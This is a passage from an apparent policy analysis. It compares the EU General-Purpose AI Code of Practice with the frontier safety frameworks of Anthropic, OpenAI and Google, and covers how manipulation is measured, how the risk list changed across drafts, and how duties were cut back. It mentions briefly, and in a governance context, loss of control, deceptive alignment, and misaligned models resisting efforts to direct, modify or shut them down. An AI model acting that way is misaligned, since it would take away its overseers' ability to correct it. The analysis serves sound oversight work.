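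Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four, with an estimated effect of 0.118 and a standard error of 0.030. The effect is almost four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.18. An experiment of this size can show that a model persuades people but could easily miss a modest improvement from one version to the next.

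These experiments use different baselines. Those with a placebo group measure how much a chatbot changes opinions compared with no persuasion, while Google's cards report how much more it changes them than one-sided written arguments do. The same model will usually appear to have a larger effect when compared with a placebo. A company would have to choose a baseline before setting a tier, as it would when measuring uplift for weapons.

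A harder problem is that these tests measure persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, but they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons. If facts persuade people most, an honest and highly informative model could get a worse score than a model that lies unconvincingly.

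Counting manipulative tactics avoids this problem but misses much of the danger. In Google's policy experiments, the version that used fewer tactics was about as effective. Training a model to stop using them might therefore make it less disrespectful to users without much reducing its influence on their opinions. A good evaluation needs both measures, and probably a third that checks whether the claims that changed people's minds were true.

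There is also no cheap substitute for human participants. When Akbulut and colleagues had language models play the participants, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. Such simulations can show what a model might do, but a simulated person changing its mind is poor evidence that a human would. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, considers safety benchmarks for all four of the Code's risks still in development. It recommends reserving the more rigorous and costly tests for some models.

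The last difficulty is estimating harm to society from the effect of individual conversations, because the harm also depends on how many people a campaign reaches and how long the effect lasts. If a campaign talks to two million voters and changes how one in a hundred plans to vote, and half of those people change back before election day, it has altered 10,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close race. If the same campaign reaches only 20,000 people, it alters 100 votes.

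An experiment before release can measure the share of people who change their minds, and a follow-up survey can measure how many change back. In the earlier tests of GPT-4o's voice, the effect almost vanished within a week. But a laboratory can't measure how many people a campaign will reach, because that depends on accounts, money and distribution. Companies learn about reach mainly by watching what happens after release, so OpenAI is right about this part of the problem.

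Under the Code, tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do. A signatory can leave its assumptions about reach until it estimates the risk. It could, for example, set one tier for models that persuade no better than one-sided written arguments, another for models that beat skilled human persuaders, and a third for models that get people in several countries to act against their own interests and suffer real losses.

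Such tiers would be crude, and the top one would be hard to test ethically, since researchers can't let a model seriously harm participants to find out whether it can. Google's severity condition has the same problem, but Google still published a threshold, marked as exploratory, and OpenAI could do the same.

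## Did the Code codify industry practice or extend it?

The Code's basic method, in which capability levels trigger safeguards, came from the companies and predates the Code's first draft. The list of four risks has a more mixed origin. Several duties on auditing, record-keeping and reporting to a regulator had little precedent in the companies' policies.

### Two readings of the Code

When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said the Code advanced principles of transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long championed. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts who chaired the drafting list "industry best practice" among their influences, along with research, international approaches and the experience of AI providers.

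METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets extracts from company policies beside passages on the same subjects from the Code and California's SB 53. The first edition, from August 2024, covered three policies, all of which used capability thresholds. The first draft of the Code appeared three months later, so the companies cannot have taken the method from it. By December 2025, twelve companies had policies. Nine of these policies had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

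Others thought the Code asked for something new. CSIS, a Washington think tank, analyzed the first draft in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* and described risk management systems as "not yet common practice" among model providers. It predicted that providers would call many of the measures too burdensome. Meta, which refused to sign, said in July 2025 that the Code went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. Google signed, but warned that slower approvals and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

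Meta objected that the Code goes beyond the AI Act, not that it goes beyond what companies were already doing. A duty can exceed the Act and still be familiar to the company that objects to it. Meta's own framework, for example, has a threshold at which it would stop developing a model. Meta refused to sign partly because it would have lost discretion, because a company can rewrite its own policy but a signatory has to justify its framework to the AI Office.

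### How the list changed

The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, had six mandatory risks. The final text has four.

| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft and final Code (March and July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
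| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Listed, with disinformation | Listed, without a separate reference to disinformation | Listed as "harmful manipulation" |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how the chairs chose the risks. They started from the Act's definition of systemic risk and considered whether harm would be fast, irreversible or likely to cascade, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. As practical tests, they also asked whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether there was "established practice" in assessing it.

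The last test comes closest to requiring the Code to follow industry, but it was easy to pass. A risk passed if some providers, scientists or other bodies had shown that aspects of it could be assessed. OpenAI's persuasion tests alone would probably have been enough for manipulation to pass.

The second draft merged automated AI research into loss of control, and the chairs did not explain why in their note on the changes. If automated research had kept its separate entry, Measure 4.1 would now require tiers for it. Signatories instead need tiers for loss of control as a whole, which is how OpenAI could publish three such tiers without including its thresholds for self-improvement. On this point the first draft was closer to the companies' policies than the final Code is, because the companies had developed clearer thresholds for automated research than for any other part of loss of control.

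The manipulation entry became narrower in one way and broader in another. The first draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge", whereas the final entry requires a strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour. The final entry also covers the manipulation of a few high-stakes decision-makers, while both 2024 drafts referred only to large-scale manipulation. The drafters also removed election interference as a named example, which OpenAI put back in its own definition in 2026.

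The CBRN entry covered only attacks with weapons in both 2024 drafts, and the drafters added accidents in 2025. The addition did not come from the three companies, whose thresholds concern attackers.

### Why discrimination became optional

The third draft moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that signatories only had to consider. The Center for Democracy & Technology's critique, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), quotes the drafters' explanation that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms.

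CDT replied that these laws leave large gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and not to the underlying models. A company that builds a recruitment tool may have to look for bias but be unable to change the model that causes it. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model providers do not run a service that large.

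CDT also disputed a second reason, which it inferred from the draft's structure. Mandatory risks apparently had to arise from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. That would seem to exclude discrimination, since even a small, outdated model can discriminate against job applicants. But CDT cited research in which larger models were better at processing African-American English and also more biased against it. It added that scale also matters, because thousands of products may inherit one model's bias.

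The drafters' appeal to other laws is not entirely convincing, because it would also be a reason to drop manipulation, which stayed on the mandatory list. Article 5 of the AI Act already bans some manipulative practices, and the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess risks to elections. The advanced-capabilities test distinguishes the two risks better, since a more capable model may well be more persuasive.

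Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the whole approach. Its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft warned that work on the listed risks would take resources from risks with better recent evidence. The company still objected to the selection in the third draft, and wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. The list that CDT and Hugging Face criticised had moved closer to that of the leading developers, none of which had a threshold for discrimination.

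### What the drafters gave up

The drafters also cut back the duties attached to each risk. The second draft had 19 commitments for providers of the most advanced models, the third had 16 and the final Code has 10. Some of the drop came from merging and tidying, but several changes reduced what companies had to do or disclose.

An early requirement would have made a company's report to the AI Office match the one it used internally to decide on a release. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that legal departments might start requiring approval before staff could research systemic risks. In December 2024, the chairs removed the requirement and instead asked for the reasoning behind the release decision. This was a sensible concession if the warning was right, because the requirement would have defeated its purpose by discouraging staff from looking for dangers.

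The second draft also contained performance indicators, many with a target of 100%. One was the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier. The third draft dropped the indicators but, according to CDT, kept the unacceptable tier, which CDT valued as a red line companies would have to set in advance. The final Code has no such tier and leaves each company to define what is acceptable.

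The provisions on publication also became weaker. CDT notes that the second draft encouraged companies to publish their frameworks and model reports with redactions, while the third required publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The final rule is close to the third draft's.

In a closing statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs said the chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" but called it "the best framework of its kind in the world". Companies clearly influenced the result, although CSIS reports that model providers made up just 4% of the roughly 1,000 participants at the first plenary. Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, where CSIS expected the more important exchanges.

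### International approaches and Recital 110

All four of the Code's risks have some basis in the AI Act, which was adopted before the drafting of the Code began, so the similarity between the Code's list and the companies' lists does not prove that the drafters copied from the companies. Article 56 of the Act requires codes of practice to take account of "international approaches". Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists risks those approaches had identified, including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and alignment, models that copy themselves or train other models, and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

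The recital shares some of the Code's language, such as the idea that a model can lower "barriers to entry" for people seeking weapons. CSIS notes that the Act drew on the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, an agreement among leading economies. The second draft of the Code of Practice lists the G7 code, along with work by the United Nations, the OECD and an international scientific panel, as a reference for deciding which risks had enough international recognition.

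The G7 published its code of conduct in October 2023, a month after Anthropic's first policy and two months before OpenAI's. Governments and companies were working on the same problems at the same time, with many of the same experts, so a common origin is at least as plausible as either side copying the other.

The recital also names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, so it does not explain why the final list has only these four risks. CDT used the recital's longer list to argue that the third draft had departed from the international consensus it was supposed to reflect. The final selection is closer to the companies' priorities than to the recital, with manipulation as the main exception.

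### Measure by measure

The table below compares some of the Code's duties with what each company's public documents contained. The results come from the Future of Life Institute's tables of November 2025, which cover selected measures from the Code (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

| Duty in the Code | Anthropic: RSP 2.2 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | Google: Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
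|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board committee that can reverse decisions | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Assurance that the risk process works | Audits of security; outside review of procedures about once a year | Independent security audits | Auditing mentioned only as an example of a safeguard |
| Ways for staff to raise concerns | Anonymous channels and protection from retaliation | Reports tracked and investigated | None mentioned |
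| Reporting to a public authority | Notice to the US government if a model needs more than basic (ASL-2) protections | No written duty to notify an outside body | Sharing information with governments when a model reaches a CCL |
| Scenarios and models of each risk | Process described, without a list of scenarios | Process described, without a list of scenarios | Process described, without a list of scenarios |

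Very little in the table was new to all three companies, but none of them already had all of it. Anthropic would have had to change its handling of staff concerns the least, and Google the most. The Code's duty to report to the AI Office went well beyond the three policies because it applies to every covered model, not only those that cross a threshold. Signatories must also keep detailed records for at least ten years.

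The gap between the Code and the companies' frameworks is larger for thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires tiers to be measurable, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative, with no clear link to particular tests or scores. The exceptions were their top thresholds for AI research, which included a figure for the pace of progress.

These tables help identify differences but cannot show how far a company complied. They cover only published documents, and the institute notes that Anthropic shares a more detailed list of dangerous CBRN capabilities with selected organisations. Some entries for Google come from an older version of its framework. The institute also sometimes paraphrases the Code loosely. For example, it describes Measure 4.1 as requiring thresholds for acceptable risk, but the measure requires tiers of capability and a separate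 explanation of what is acceptable.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used a stricter standard. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are not those of the Code, so a low score does not mean that a company breaks it, but several of the weakest areas are ones the Code regulates:

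- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already identified.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments, not how well the companies carry them out, so a company with careful practices but a short framework would score poorly. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring requires judgment.

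Their most relevant result for the Code is that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, far above Anthropic's 34%. The Code requires each signatory's framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". If that means matching the best practice among competitors, the Code can require more of every company while introducing few practices that are new to the industry. However, the Code's second draft cautioned against reading the phrase too strictly, since a state-of-the-art framework need not be the most thorough or the most cautious.

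### The four risks before March 2025

The Code's third draft settled the list of four systemic risks in March 2025. The next table shows what the three companies had done about each risk by then. "Tested" includes published research as well as pre-release tests.

| Risk | Named in a policy | Threshold | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | All three | All three | All three |
| Loss of control | All three, under other names | All three, for parts of the risk | All three, for parts of the risk |
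| Cyber offence | All three | OpenAI and Google | All three |
| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI before releases; Google and Anthropic in research |

Of the twelve possible pairings of company and risk, nine had a threshold. This count is generous to the companies on loss of control, because a threshold for automated research qualifies. The choice of date makes little difference. Google added deceptive alignment to its framework in February 2025, after the first two drafts of the Code, but the framework already had a threshold for AI research, which already qualified.

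CBRN is the clearest case of codification. For cyber offence, the Code turned the practice of two companies into a duty for all three.

The case that the Code codified industry practice is weakest for manipulation. Google had tested its models for persuasion and deception in research published in March 2024, and Anthropic had measured how persuasive its models were the following month, but neither had made such testing part of its policy. As late as May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's RSP described highly persuasive AI as "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. When the final Code made addressing manipulation mandatory in July, none of the three companies had a threshold for it.

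METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template published a month later that companies could adapt to meet the Code, shows the difficulty of defining risk tiers for harmful manipulation. METR wrote sample tiers and example scenarios for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For manipulation, it suggested some safeguards but gave no scenarios and left only an ellipsis after the words "Risk tier". The gap may partly reflect METR's expertise, since it normally works on autonomous AI, but METR also had no industry threshold to borrow.

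By December 2026 the companies' public documents pointed to ten of the twelve possible thresholds. Anthropic had added one for cyber offence in its compliance framework, Google had added one for manipulation, and OpenAI no longer had one for manipulation. Anthropic may also have a manipulation threshold, which would make eleven, but its public description is unclear on this.

### What caused the later revisions?

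Timing alone cannot show that the Code caused these changes, because California passed SB 53 less than three months after the Code appeared, and both require large developers to have a framework and explain how they assess dangerous capabilities. Features that only one of them requires are the best evidence of which one influenced the companies.

Publication is one such feature, since only California's SB 53 requires it in every case. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have public compliance frameworks mainly because of that law. OpenAI also took its figures for harm and its clause about crimes from SB 53.

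SB 53 does not count manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so the Code is a likelier reason for companies to cover it. OpenAI's framework lists compliance with the Code as one of its purposes, so there is little doubt that its manipulation heading came from the Code. The link is less clear for Anthropic. By December 2025, the EU duties had applied for four months, but Anthropic had not yet added manipulation to its public description. It made that change no later than a few days before the Commission could start enforcing the duties. Approaching enforcement may have influenced Anthropic more than signing the Code did. Or Anthropic may have already covered manipulation in the version for the AI Office and only later updated its public description.

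Google added its manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed SB 53, so the Code is the more likely legal influence. But Google had been studying persuasion since at least 2024 and might have added the threshold anyway.

The wording of the same revision is better evidence. Google's description of misalignment and the final Code both use the verbs "direct, modify, or shut down", in that order, and the second draft of the Code did not contain them. Coincidence seems unlikely, but the phrase could have come first from either Google or the Code's drafters, since Google was among the providers that commented on the drafts.

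The changes in version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, are harder to attribute to the Code. This version includes a fuller explanation of how Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the main subject of Measures 4.1 and 4.2. But California's SB 53 also requires developers to describe their thresholds, and Google uses one document to address both it and the Code. The framework's new lower capability levels bring it closer to the Code's system of tiers, but SB 53 also allows for several tiers, and neither text requires a level for less severe harm.

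The Code's first draft may have influenced Nvidia, a company other than the three compared here. METR lists the risks in Nvidia's framework as including "Persuasion and Manipulation", unlawful discrimination "at-scale", cyber offence and CBRN. Five of the six entries in the draft concerned these subjects or loss of control, and one had the exact heading "persuasion and manipulation". If Nvidia took its list from the draft, then even the part that the drafters later made optional influenced a company's framework.

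The two laws also give companies different reasons to write carefully. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise little and write vaguely. Under the Code, vagueness can itself be a failure to comply, because tiers have to be measurable. A public document written for both regimes will tend to be as specific as the company's lawyers think safe, while more detailed commitments can go into the confidential version for the AI Office.

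### New practice or new paperwork?

OpenAI's compliance framework appears largely to restate the Preparedness Framework. It has a heading for manipulation but no tier under it. OpenAI did not refer to the compliance framework when Astra reached the top cyber threshold.

One passage suggests that OpenAI changed its practice. The company reports that it now makes the estimates of harm that Measure 3.4 requires, except for manipulation. Its Preparedness Framework is built around capability thresholds and safeguards and doesn't require such estimates. OpenAI may have started making them for the Code, or it may be using the Code's terms for judgments that its Safety Advisory Group was already making.

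The best evidence that the Code extended Anthropic's practice is the outside testing of Claude Mythos Preview for all four of the Code's risks. The RSP had no threshold for two of those risks, so it cannot be the reason the tests covered all four, though government testers may have had their own reasons for choosing these subjects.

Google went furthest on manipulation, setting a threshold and running large experiments. This work added to its safety testing, but it also continued research that began before the first draft of the Code.

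The Model Reports should contain better evidence. The AI Office could compare an early report with a later one and see whether a company had added tests, changed a safeguard or only rewritten the explanation. It receives these reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, so it can make that comparison long before outsiders can.
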